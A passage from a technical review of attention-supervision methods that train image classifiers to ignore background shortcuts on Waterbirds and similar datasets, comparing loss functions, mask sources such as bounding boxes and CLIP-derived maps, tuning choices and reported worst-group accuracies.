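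A network could still lower either penalty by shrinking all its gradients, on the bird as well as on the water. Many later methods therefore compute the penalty on a map that they have first rescaled, so that only the relative values matter. Rao and colleagues compare four such penalties. Writing $H$ for the rescaled map and $n$ for its number of cells, these are:

- a generalized form of the 2017 loss, $\sum (1-M)H^2$, which accepts any differentiable map;
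- the L1 loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum|M-H|$, which measures the distance between map and mask;
- a per-pixel cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum M\log H$, which looks only at cells inside the mask;
- their own energy loss, which is minus the share of the map that lies inside the mask.

CAMAL, the method of Hundal and colleagues, minimizes the mean outside the mask minus the mean inside, $\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}$. Because these are means, the size of the object matters less. If an object covers 10 of 196 cells, raising one object cell lowers the loss about nineteen times as much as lowering one background cell by the same amount.

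Yang's method, R4RR, treats map and mask as probability distributions over the cells. It divides the reference map by its sum to get a distribution $P$. (This reference map comes from a vision-language model instead of a human annotator.) It rescales the network's class activation map to run from 0 to 1 and applies a softmax over the cells to get a distribution $Q$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

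$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{uv}P_{uv}\log\frac{P_{uv}}{Q_{uv}}, \qquad Q_{uv} = \frac{e^{H_{uv}}}{\sum_{u'v'}e^{H_{u'v'}}}.$$

If the reference map is an ordinary region mask with $m$ cells on the object, substituting $Q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \log\sum_{uv}e^{H_{uv}} - \mu_{\text{in}} - \log m.$$

So R4RR, like CAMAL, rewards a high mean map value on the object. CAMAL subtracts this mean from the mean outside the object, while R4RR subtracts it from a kind of soft total over the whole map.

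The differences are easiest to see on a 3 by 3 grid with an object in two cells. The table gives the loss (lower is better) for three maps: one that highlights a single object cell, one that highlights exactly the two object cells, and one that is flat.

| Loss | One object cell | Whole object | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized 2017 loss | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Energy | −1 | −1 | −0.22 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | infinite | 0 | 0 |
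| L1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.78 |
| CAMAL | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| R4RR | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

The per-pixel cross-entropy gives the flat map a perfect score because it doesn't penalize the background, which makes it an odd choice for removing a background shortcut. The generalized 2017 loss and the energy loss give the same score whether the map covers one object cell or both. L1, CAMAL and R4RR all give a better score to a map that covers the whole object.

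Which preference is better depends on the mask and on what one thinks a classifier should use. Rao and colleagues, who train with bounding boxes, like the energy loss because it lets the network use any part of the box. Hundal and colleagues consider it a defect if a loss only suppresses the background. To demonstrate this, they shifted, shrank or enlarged real masks by increasing amounts and treated the results as attribution maps. CAMAL's loss rose almost perfectly in step with the size of each change. A loss that only suppressed the background tracked the shifts much less well (rank correlations of 0.50, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 for CAMAL) and did not change when the masks shrank. However, the test involves no trained classifier and assumes that a classifier should use the whole object.

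Another oddity in R4RR's column is that even the ideal map has a loss of 0.83. When the map's values are between 0 and 1, the softmax can't make any cell in $Q$ more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as large as any other, so $Q$ can never match a mask that is zero outside the object. On a 7 by 7 grid with an object in ten cells, the loss is 1.59 for a flat map and 0.89 for an ideal one. Concentrating a flat map on the object can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.7, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

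### Penalties on features

All of these losses act on a map. Some methods skip it and act on the network's internal features.

*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni) does this for convolutional networks, whose layers preserve the rough layout of the image. It uses X-rays with text tags in the corners that give away the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues use the tags as a stand-in for a shortcut. They add up the activations of all feature maps in a layer and penalize the total inside the marked region. They do this at several layers, shrinking the mask to fit each layer's grid. The penalty applies to any activation over the tag, whichever class it supports.

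They argue against gradient penalties because a tag can fade from a deep network's input gradients and still show up in its later layers, which they illustrate with chest X-rays and a ResNet-18. They also prove that suppressing every activation a marked pixel can influence is enough to bring that pixel's input gradient to zero. In a deep layer, those activations cover a wide area. In practice, their method widens the mask by only one pixel on each side, because a larger penalty region could restrict the network too much. The proof therefore doesn't cover the practical method, although they report that less than 1% of the strongest quarter of input gradients fell on the tags after training.

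ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, uses two versions of each picture. One is the full image $x$. The other, $\tilde{x}$, keeps the object and shuffles the background pixels, with a new shuffle each time. The penalty is the distance between the network's features for the two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \lVert o(x) - o(\tilde{x})\rVert_2,$$

where $o$ is the output of a late layer, in their experiments the one after the final averaging. If the features are the same with and without a recognizable background, then whatever the network computes from them can't depend on what the shuffling destroyed.

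This tests a large change to the background, whereas a gradient measures the response to a tiny one. In the earlier example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, a gradient penalty at $x=2$ is zero, even though the outputs at $x=2$ and $x=0$ differ by 1.

Viviano and colleagues chose shuffling to avoid shifting the distribution of pixel intensities, so a shuffled lake is still roughly as blue as the original. A network that recognized water by its average colour could therefore keep the ActDiff penalty low and still use that shortcut.

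A simpler alternative is to train only on the shuffled copies, with no penalty, and test on ordinary images. The network then can't learn what a lake looks like, but it doesn't learn to ignore one either, and nothing in training controls how it responds to real backgrounds at test time. ActDiff shows the network the full image throughout training and penalizes it for responding to the background.

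Viviano and colleagues compared these approaches on 500 synthetic training images that contained either one cross or two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the number of crosses by its position, and the corners were swapped in the validation and test images. The score was AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the images, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. Ordinary training scored 0 on the validation images, as expected of a network that used only the box. Networks trained with ActDiff or on shuffled copies learned to count crosses. GradMask and the 2017 loss kept the network from using the shortcut, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

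### Setting the weight of the penalty

Values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable across papers because the losses have different scales. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, Hundal and colleagues used 1 throughout, and Yang tuned $\lambda$ to 295 on Waterbirds-95, 496 on Waterbirds-100 and 11 on a set of meat photographs.

Developers would normally try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images, which are held out from training. This fails when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Suppose every waterbird in the validation set is on water. A network that classifies by background scores 100%, while one that uses the bird but misclassifies some images might score 90%. Choosing by accuracy would select the network that uses the shortcut, and would therefore tend to select a $\lambda$ close to zero.

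Ross and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring validation accuracy and increasing $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have similar magnitudes. In their experiments, values of $\lambda$ in this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and setting $\lambda$ too high or too low by a factor of ten made little difference.

The rule doesn't apply to every loss. With Yang's weight of 496, the ideal map in the 7 by 7 example would still have a penalty of about 440, far above any ordinary cross-entropy. Most of that penalty is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The small gap between flat and ideal maps may partly explain the large weight. Yang's search stopped at 500, so the best value could be higher. A run with $\lambda$ a quarter larger had a worst-group accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 84.8% for the chosen setting, a difference well within the variation between runs.

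Other papers tune on validation images in which the shortcut fails. Viviano and colleagues reverse the shortcut, and Zhang and colleagues reassign the text tags so that, in one dataset, healthy lungs get the tag that marked pneumonia in training. Yang runs 50 automated trials per method and selects the settings by accuracy on Waterbirds validation images, weighting the four combinations of bird and background equally. The Waterbirds-100 validation set has 465 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 134 waterbirds on each background, so 600 of its 1,199 images contradict the shortcut, although the training set contains no such images.

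That is a lot of information about the shortcut, and a developer who had only confounded data could not tune this way. The comparison with other methods can still be fair if they all get the same validation images, as they do in Yang's Waterbirds experiments. But the resulting accuracy is what mask training can achieve when someone has already collected several hundred counterexamples. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, describe the validation images of Waterbirds-100 as fully confounded, so results reported under the same dataset name may come from models tuned with quite different information about the shortcut.

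Yang recognized the problem on Decoy MNIST, where the available validation images came from the biased training set. The thesis reuses the Waterbirds-100 settings instead of tuning new ones, but it still picks the final version of each network by accuracy on the biased validation images.

Even with suitable validation images, there may be no single best $\lambda$, because a larger one can improve the map but lower the accuracy. Rao and colleagues train with three values of $\lambda$ and keep each saved version of the network unless another beats it on all three measures: classification, IoU and share inside the mask. Users can then see the trade-off and choose a version.

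### Computing maps for a whole batch

Training with maps made from gradients takes a lot of computation. Lowering a penalty on a gradient requires calculating how that gradient changes with each parameter, which means differentiating twice. Zhang and colleagues measured speed and memory use on small batches of 16 images. A ResNet-18 ran at 38.5 training steps per second without a penalty, 12.5 with the 2017 loss and 36.7 with their activation penalty. For VGG-16, an older and larger network, the 2017 loss also more than doubled memory use, from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes.

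Taking the map from a later layer makes training faster, because the calculation doesn't have to go back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues found that penalizing maps from an intermediate layer made training 1.7 times as fast as penalizing maps at the pixels, with similar improvements in the pixel-level maps. On Waterbirds, R4RR avoids the extra backward pass by using class activation maps, which require only the feature maps and the weights of the final layer.

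Grad-CAM does need gradients, and a separate set for each image. With a batch of 32 images, the obvious procedure takes 32 additional backward passes. Hundal and colleagues reduce this to one. They add up the true-label scores of all images in the batch and differentiate the sum. Let $S_b$ be the score of image $b$ and $A_{b'}$ the feature maps of image $b'$. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{b'}}\sum_b S_b = \sum_b\frac{\partial S_b}{\partial A_{b'}} = \frac{\partial S_{b'}}{\partial A_{b'}}.$$

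The last step assumes that one image's features have no effect on another image's score, so every term except $b=b'$ is zero. Hundal and colleagues state this assumption but do not discuss batch normalization, a common type of layer that violates it.

During training, a batch normalization layer subtracts the average over the current batch from each feature and divides by the spread, so every image affects the others. To see how much this can matter, take a simplified layer that only subtracts the average. Each image has one feature $a_b$, and its score is $S_b = w_b(a_b - \bar{a})$, where $w_b$ is the weight for its true label. Differentiating the sum of the scores gives

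$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_{b'}}\sum_b S_b = w_{b'} - \bar{w},$$

whereas the correct gradient for a single image is $w_{b'}(1-1/B)$ in a batch of $B$ images. The shortcut calculation has subtracted the average weight $\bar{w}$. If all the images have the same label, the result is zero and the map disappears. In a typical Waterbirds batch, about 77% of the images are landbirds. With weights of 1 for landbirds and −1 for waterbirds, the calculation would give about 0.46 and −1.54 instead of values close to 1 and −1.

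Whether this happens in practice depends on where the code reads the feature maps. In a ResNet, only averaging and a weighted sum come after the last block, so the method is exact for feature maps taken from the end of that block, whatever the earlier layers do. Hundal and colleagues say they use the final convolutional layer. In a ResNet-18, a batch normalization layer comes directly after that convolution, so reading the maps between the two would mix the images. Standard vision transformers don't have this problem because they normalize within each image.

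The paper also says that the method extends to integrated gradients and similar techniques. Those techniques start at the pixels, and in a ResNet every batch normalization layer lies between the pixels and the score. The extension is therefore safe only if those layers use fixed averages, as they do after training, or if the network has no such layers.

The method increased training time by between 0.2% and 5% for ResNet-18, but by between 30% and 73% for the five other networks Hundal and colleagues tested.

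### When to start the penalty

A developer also has to decide whether to apply the mask penalty from the start of training. Starting early may help because a network that trains on labels alone may learn the shortcut before the penalty has any effect. But a strong penalty at the start could keep the network from learning to tell the classes apart. Yang tested three schedules on Waterbirds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over five runs, and the last row shows ordinary training without reference maps.

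| Schedule | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification first, then both losses | 87.1 ± 2.7 | 84.8 ± 1.0 |
| Both losses from the start | 65.9 ± 3.7 | 63.4 ± 7.2 |
| Alignment first, then classification | 67.6 ± 2.2 | 44.6 ± 8.4 |
| Ordinary training | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 40.3 ± 5.5 |

The results depended heavily on the schedule. On Waterbirds-100, starting with alignment was barely better than using no reference maps, and on Waterbirds-95 both alternative schedules were worse than ordinary training. Someone who tried only one of those alternatives could have concluded that the method doesn't work.

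Yang's explanation is that the classification phase gives the network a stable representation, which alignment can then move away from the background. It is still surprising that this works on Waterbirds-100, where the network spends 73 of its 200 passes through the data learning from labels that never penalize the shortcut. One possible reason, which the schedule test doesn't check, is that the network had already learned useful bird features from ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds, so alignment only had to make the network use them.

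When alignment begins, R4RR also resets the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and on Waterbirds-100 it cuts the learning rate to about an eighth of its previous value. Part of the gain could come from these changes rather than from the timing. The exact starting point seems to matter little, since worst-group accuracy was 83.9% when alignment began ten passes earlier and 83.1% when it began ten passes later.

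It is too early to call this a general rule. CAMAL's published loss has no separate classification phase, and its networks also began with ImageNet training. On the meat photographs, Yang's own tuning started alignment at pass 2 of 150, almost the same as using both losses from the start.

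## Where do the masks come from, and how accurate must they be?

Attention supervision needs a mask or a reference map for every image it supervises. Waterbirds already had masks, because the dataset's makers had cut the birds out along existing outlines. For most other datasets, somebody has to produce the masks or maps. The methods for doing so differ in how much human work they take and in the errors they introduce.

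| Source | Human work | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn by a person | tracing each object | slips at the edges, disputes over what belongs to the object |
| Bounding box | one rectangle per object | includes some background |
| Map from a vision-language model | a few phrases per task | patchy, or on the wrong thing |
| Promptable segmentation model | a prompt, plus checking | can neatly outline the wrong thing |
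| Mask the classifier learns itself | none | can settle on the shortcut |

### Boxes, and how few of them are enough

Rao and colleagues tested boxes mainly on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs in which one picture can have several labels. If a photograph contains three sheep, the mask for "sheep" combines all three boxes.

They then cut the number of boxes. With boxes on 25 images (1% of the VOC training set), the share inside the box rose by up to 23 points, while F1, a classification score that combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.3 points. IoU rose much less, and that gain came with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were very similar to those with boxes on all of them.

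The boxes can also be loose. When Rao and colleagues enlarged them by 10%, 25% and 50% during training, networks trained with the energy loss were essentially unaffected, while those trained with the L1 loss got markedly worse. This makes sense, since only the L1 loss rewards a map for filling the box, and a bigger box contains more background. But an enlarged box still contains the whole object, so the experiment didn't test boxes that cut off half the object or miss it.

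On Waterbirds-100 they again drew boxes on a random 1% of the training images, about 48 in all. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss, averaged over four runs. So a few dozen boxes help, although the better network still misclassified 44% of these birds.

### From a phrase to a map

Petryk and colleagues' method, GALS (Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification), gets its reference maps from CLIP instead of having people draw them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Its training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image and dissimilar when it doesn't.

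For Waterbirds, the developer writes two phrases, "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird". CLIP compares each phrase with the image and produces a similarity score. GALS then applies Grad-CAM to CLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, using this similarity in place of the class score, so the map shows which parts of the image make it match the phrase. GALS averages the two phrases' maps, but occasionally one is zero everywhere and GALS uses only the other. It scales the resulting 7 by 7 grid to values between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Subtracting this map from one gives a measure of how irrelevant each pixel is, and a variant of the 2017 loss uses these values to penalize the classifier's gradients.

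For GALS, CLIP only has to find the bird, and the classifier learns to tell landbirds from waterbirds. CLIP doesn't have to be good at telling them apart. When Yang used it directly for that task, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 43.8%.

CLIP sometimes fails to locate the bird. Petryk and colleagues show a Waterbirds image and a photograph of meat for which CLIP's map is poor, and in both cases the classifier trained with such maps also fails to ignore the distractors. Hundal and colleagues show examples of CLIP maps for photographs of pets and flowers that are fragmented, incomplete or partly off the object, but they don't report how often this happens.

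To measure the effect of training on such maps, they trained six kinds of network on three datasets, once with segmentation masks and once with CLIP maps. For a ResNet-18 on the pets, the average IoU was 67.1% with the masks and 2.5% with the CLIP maps. Ordinary training, in a separate set of runs, had given 10.8%, so the CLIP maps seem to have made alignment worse. Yet accuracy was about the same overall, and the masks gave the higher average in only half of the 18 comparisons. These test sets have no planted shortcut, so a classifier loses little accuracy by using the wrong region. Poor maps can therefore ruin alignment without hurting ordinary accuracy, but this experiment doesn't show that they would protect a classifier when the background changes.

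R4RR, Yang's method, also starts from CLIP but cleans up the maps with an existing system, WeCLIP+. The developer writes two lists of terms, one for the object and one for the background. For Waterbirds, the first list is "bird" and the second covers backgrounds such as water, shorelines and vegetation. Each term goes into the template "a clean origami of ...", which WeCLIP+ uses because it works well. Grad-CAM on CLIP again gives a rough first map. A refinement module then combines CLIP's features with those of DINO, a vision network trained on unlabeled images, and uses CLIP's attention layers to spread the map over the rest of the object. The result looks more like a segmentation mask than a heatmap. The module needs some training on the dataset's images, but CLIP and DINO stay fixed.

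The choice of models made little difference. The standard version, which uses CLIP, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% on Waterbirds-100. Replacing CLIP with OpenCLIP gave 85.6%, and replacing it with SigLIP2 gave 81.6%.

Much of the added precision is lost before the classifier trains on it. R4RR compares maps on the grid of the classifier's last layer, which is 7 by 7 for a ResNet-50 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It shrinks the reference map by nearest-neighbour sampling, so each of the 49 cells copies the value of a single pixel from a block of 1,024. A heron's legs can fall between the sampled pixels and vanish, in which case tracing them by hand has no benefit for this method.

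Promptable segmentation models outline whatever object a user's prompt specifies. Hundal and colleagues cite Meta's SAM 3 (2025) as making high-quality masks much cheaper, though their own experiments use masks that came with the datasets. Approving a finished outline is much less work than tracing one, but a person still has to decide what to prompt for.

### Masks learned from labels alone

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, give the classifier no outside information about regions. They add small networks, which they call mask estimators, to several stages of a convolutional network. At stage $\ell$ the estimator reads the feature maps and sets each grid cell to 0 or 1. The network multiplies its processed features $T_\ell$ by this mask $B_\ell$:

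$$O_\ell = T_\ell \odot B_\ell.$$

AIM keeps only the features in cells with a 1. It starts at the deepest and coarsest stage, enlarges the masked features, adds them to those of the next finer stage, and classifies the image from the final sum. A hard choice between 0 and 1 would normally block gradients, because a tiny change in the estimator's output doesn't flip the choice. AIM therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, a standard method that lets training adjust such choices.

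The estimators learn from the classification loss at each stage. On Waterbirds, AIM adds a penalty on the size of the mask:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \left[-\log p^{(\ell)}_y + 6\,(r_\ell - \tau)^2\right],$$

where $r_\ell$ is the share of cells the mask keeps and $\tau$ is a target. The target starts at 100% and falls during training to, say, 25% or 35%. So the developer chooses how much of the image to keep, and training chooses which parts.

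The method has no masks to learn from, yet with ConvNeXt-tiny it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%, depending on the settings. The gains were much smaller or absent with older networks. A ResNet-50 rose from 41.3% to 52.2% in one version, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, but fell to 40.1% in another. A ResNet-101 gained about two points.

Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to choose a subset of regions will keep the ones that generalize best. It is hard to see why that would happen on Waterbirds-100, where the background predicts every training label perfectly. The size limit doesn't favour the bird either, since a quarter of the grid has plenty of room for water. The preference for birds probably comes from somewhere else, most likely ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained part of ConvNeXt had a learning rate of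 0.000007, compared with 0.001 for the ResNets, so training may have changed its original features less. This is a guess, but it would fit the difference between the networks.

Nor do the gains in accuracy follow the gains in alignment. One ConvNeXt version reached 77.1% in the worst group of Waterbirds-100 while the share of attribution on the bird stayed at 57.2%, the same as without AIM. On Waterbirds-95, Alshami and colleagues varied the target size. These are the results for the version with masks at three stages:

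| Share of cells to keep | Attribution on the bird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 63.5% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 25% | 74.2% | 91.7% |
| 40% | 41.7% | 90.7% |

Going from 10% to 40% halved the attribution on the bird and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The network that kept 40% had less attribution on the bird than the ordinary one but still scored 11 points higher.

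AIM has no way to receive information about which region the developer had in mind. The training labels of Waterbirds-100 fit both birds and backgrounds, so AIM would learn the same masks whether the task was to classify birds or backgrounds. If the "right" region is any region useful for predicting the training labels, the water qualifies. Alshami and colleagues want features on the object, and they check for them with outlines of the birds, so their evaluation relies on the human judgement that AIM leaves out of training.

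### How much error can R4RR tolerate?

Yang tested R4RR's sensitivity to bad maps by corrupting a fixed 15% of the training maps, either blurring them strongly or inverting them so that the background became the target. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy over five runs.

| Maps | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.1 ± 2.7 | 84.8 ± 1.0 | 60.9 ± 3.4 |
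| 15% blurred | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 85.0 ± 1.4 | 58.7 ± 4.6 |
| 15% inverted | 87.0 ± 0.8 | 84.0 ± 0.8 | 59.4 ± 5.2 |

None of these changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Yang concludes that R4RR is robust to moderate errors. On this reading, the maps supply essential information about where the bird is, and the correct majority outweighs the errors. But the results are also consistent with a gain that doesn't depend on precise regions. The extra loss may help in some other way, for example by disrupting a rule the network has already learned.

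Corrupting 15% of the maps can't decide between these readings, because both predict that little will change. A calculation shows how mild the test is. Take a 7 by 7 grid with the object in ten cells, and suppose the network can't memorize which images have inverted maps. What matters then is the average target. If a fraction $q$ of the maps is inverted, the average target is

$$\bar P_{\text{object}} = \frac{1-q}{10}, \qquad \bar P_{\text{background}} = \frac{q}{39}$$

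per cell. At $q = 0.15$ that is 0.085 for an object cell and 0.004 for a background cell, so the object still gets about 22 times as much. Even the ideal map, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, becomes only 0.041 and 0.015 after R4RR's softmax. The average target is more extreme than anything the classifier's map can reach, so the ideal map remains the one with the lowest loss. In this simplified setting it stays the best until about 59% of the maps are inverted. To separate the readings, an experiment would have to make most or all of the maps wrong.

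Yang's other test swaps components between R4RR and GALS. Each combination got its own 50 tuning trials, and the numbers are again worst-group accuracies.

| Training objective | Maps | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 71.2 | 40.3 | 48.0 |
| GALS, best version | GALS | 76.0 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| GALS | R4RR | 70.4 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| R4RR | GALS, from CLIP's ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 52.3 |
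| R4RR | GALS, from CLIP's transformer | 71.6 | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| R4RR | R4RR | 87.1 | 84.8 | 60.9 |

(For the complete method on Waterbirds-100, the thesis gives 85.6% in this comparison and 84.8% elsewhere.)

On Waterbirds-100, R4RR's refined maps did not help the GALS objective, which scored about the same as ordinary training, while R4RR's objective did well even with GALS's cruder maps. Yang therefore attributes the gain primarily to R4RR's objective and schedule. That explanation fits Waterbirds-100 but not the red-meat photographs, where R4RR's objective with GALS's maps did worse than the GALS objective with R4RR's maps. Better maps also helped within R4RR, adding 9 to 12 points on Waterbirds-100 and 9 to 10 on red meat.

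The swap also changes several things at once, because R4RR's "objective" includes a different loss, a different kind of map and an initial phase of pure classification. Without that phase, R4RR's loss and maps reached only 63.4% on Waterbirds-100, so a good part of the gap to 40.9% may be due to it.

GALS's maps come from the word "bird" and presumably fall on the bird much of the time, so the test compares two imperfect guesses about where the bird is. The 72.6% and 76.2% show that a coarse guess can produce most of the gain, but they aren't evidence for the second reading because the test leaves open whether a wrong guess would do the same.

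### Who decides what is relevant?

On Waterbirds-100, the developer can change the task without altering any training images or labels. Petryk and colleagues replaced "bird" with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and tested the classifier on identifying backgrounds. Its accuracy with the groups weighted equally rose from 86.8% to 89.0%, and its worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%. Rao and colleagues got a similar effect by treating everything outside the box as relevant, which raised worst-group accuracy on backgrounds from 56.6% to 62.8%.

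Their starting figures for the two tasks, 43.4% for birds and 56.6% for backgrounds, add up to 100%. For an image of a waterbird on land, the network has two possible answers, one right for the bird task and the other for the background task. The developer's choice of mask determines which answer counts as the mistake.

R4RR's background lists involve more of these choices. For Decoy MNIST, whose digit images have a grey patch in one corner, the list includes "corner" and "patch", so the developer has more or less told the method what the shortcut is. For the red-meat photographs, the list includes sauces. Petryk and colleagues note that sauce appears more often with baby back ribs than with steak in this dataset. A machine learning researcher might call sauce a spurious feature, while a cook might say it is part of how one recognizes ribs, and neither would be making a factual error about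 the photographs.

Medical images raise a different problem because some have nothing to outline. One of Hundal and colleagues' datasets consists of breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant, with masks for the lesions. The evidence that an image is normal is that no part of it contains a lesion, and it isn't obvious what a mask for that should look like.

Annotators can also disagree about how much of an object matters, or be wrong. In one experiment, Petryk and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether captions described someone as a man, a woman or neither, with "a photo of a person" as the phrase. Using this phrase treats the surroundings as irrelevant and clothes as legitimate evidence, which some people would dispute. The labels came from the captions, and nobody had asked the people in the photographs.

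For training, it matters a great deal whether such errors are random or systematic. If different annotators make mistakes in different places, their errors partly cancel out, as the inverted maps did in Yang's test. If all the annotators, or a model used in their place, make the same mistake, more masks only reinforce it. Yang warns that the classifier may inherit such errors from the model that makes the maps. CLIP was trained on web images, in which ducks are presumably often on water, so its errors could favour the shortcut that the maps should remove. The thesis contains some sign of this. When CLIP was used to choose between "landbird" and "waterbird", the peak of its map was on the bird in only 32% of images. GALS and R4RR use CLIP for the easier task of locating the bird, and the quality of their maps depends on CLIP doing better at that task.

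## How much does mask supervision raise accuracy when the shortcut fails?

If a classifier stops using the background, its accuracy should rise on test images where the background misleads and may fall where the background still helps. *$A^2$* lists earlier Waterbirds results that show both effects. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% in the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group and needs to know the background of every training image, had 93.5% and 91.4%. It gained 18.8 points in the worst group and lost 3.8 points on average. The average evidently weights the groups by their share of the training set, so it mostly reflects accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds.

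An accuracy gain from mask training therefore means something different on a test set that breaks the shortcut than on an ordinary test set, where any shortcut still works.

### Waterbirds with and without counterexamples

In the most recent comparison, a thesis from May 2026, Yang trains a ResNet-50 five times with R4RR and five times with each of several other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over the five runs.

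| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 40.3 ± 5.5 |
| Class weighting | more weight on the rarer label | 70.8 ± 2.2 | 32.9 ± 10.6 |
| ABN | an attention map the network learns by itself | 62.9 ± 5.0 | 34.6 ± 7.1 |
| AFR | more weight on images a first model predicts poorly | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 38.4 ± 4.3 |
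| GALS | reference maps from CLIP | 76.0 ± 1.9 | 57.2 ± 5.5 |
| R4RR | refined reference maps | 87.1 ± 2.7 | 84.8 ± 1.0 |

On Waterbirds-100, R4RR raised accuracy in the worst group from 40.3% to 84.8%. Average accuracy, with the four groups weighted equally, rose from 70.2% to 89.1%. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs. All the methods used the same 600 counterexamples in the validation set.

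On Waterbirds-95, the best method was AFR (Automatic Feature Reweighting), which uses no maps. It beat R4RR by 3.3 points, though part of that lead may come from how Yang tuned the two methods. For AFR, Yang tried 165 combinations of settings in each run and kept the one with the highest *worst-group* accuracy on the validation images. For R4RR, Yang ran a single search of 50 trials and kept the settings with the highest equally weighted average. But AFR also leads on that average, by 91.9% to 90.2%, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

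The benefit of GALS on Waterbirds-100 seems fragile. In the original paper, Petryk and colleagues trained each network ten times, and GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5% on Waterbirds-95 and from 34.3% to 56.7% on Waterbirds-100. Yang's 57.2% is close to the latter figure, but it comes from a variant that takes its maps from CLIP's transformer. With the original design, which uses CLIP's ResNet-50, Yang got only 38.1 ± 6.3%, about the same as ordinary training. The settings Petryk and colleagues published lie within the range that Yang searched, so it isn't clear why the search did so much worse. It could have picked settings that did well once by luck, or some detail of the code or data could be responsible. Yang's Waterbirds-100 training set, for example, has ten fewer landbirds and ten more waterbirds than the original.

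Baselines also vary between papers. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-100 gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.3% for Petryk and colleagues, 40.3% for Yang and 43.4% for Rao and colleagues. Comparing a method with another paper's baseline could therefore make it appear to gain about nine points.

Changing the network matters at least as much. AIM, the method that learns its own masks from labels alone, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95 from 81.6% to as much as 92.7% in Alshami and colleagues' main comparison. That beats every result in Yang's table, but AIM used a ConvNeXt, which scored ten points higher than Yang's ResNet-50 when neither used masks. With a ResNet-50, AIM reached at most 52.2% on Waterbirds-100, compared with R4RR's 84.8%. On the same network, outside information about the bird's location has therefore produced a much larger gain than masks learned from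 labels alone, although the two papers tuned their methods differently.

AIM also raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on TravelingBirds, from 59.5% to 77.4%. The shortcut fails in this test because the backgrounds that go with the labels in training no longer do so at test time.

### Why reweighting needs counterexamples

AFR takes an ordinary trained network, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer with more weight on images the original network predicted poorly. If the original network relies on water, it will give a pelican in a forest a low probability of being a waterbird. AFR then gives this image more weight, without needing background labels.

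The two-feature classifier from the discussion of the 2017 loss shows why this can work so well with 5% counterexamples but not at all without any. The network computes $z = v x_o + w x_b$, where the bird feature $x_o$ and the background feature $x_b$ are each $+1$ for "water" and $-1$ for "land". An image with a matching background has a margin of $v+w$ in favour of the right answer, and a counterexample has a margin of $v-w$. The cross-entropy for a margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$.

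Waterbirds-95 has 4,555 training images with matching backgrounds and 240 counterexamples. If each counterexample counts $c$ times, the total loss is

$$4555\,\ell(v+w) + 240\,c\,\ell(v-w).$$

We can hold $v$ at 1, as if the bird feature were hard to strengthen. In ordinary training, where $c = 1$, the loss is lowest at about $w = 2.2$. The background weight is then larger than the bird weight, so the network gets every counterexample wrong. With $c = 19$, the two terms have almost equal weight, and the best value of $w$ is practically zero.

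On Waterbirds-100, the second term is gone, because there are no images for it to count. All that remains is

$$C\,\ell(v+w),$$

where $C$ is the sum of whatever weights the images have. Changing the weights changes only $C$. A network with $v=3$ and $w=0$ has the same loss as one with $v=0$ and $w=3$, but on a test image with the wrong background the first has a margin of 3 and the second a margin of −3. AFR can still find images that the first network predicted poorly, such as birds that are small or half hidden, but their backgrounds match their labels like all the others.

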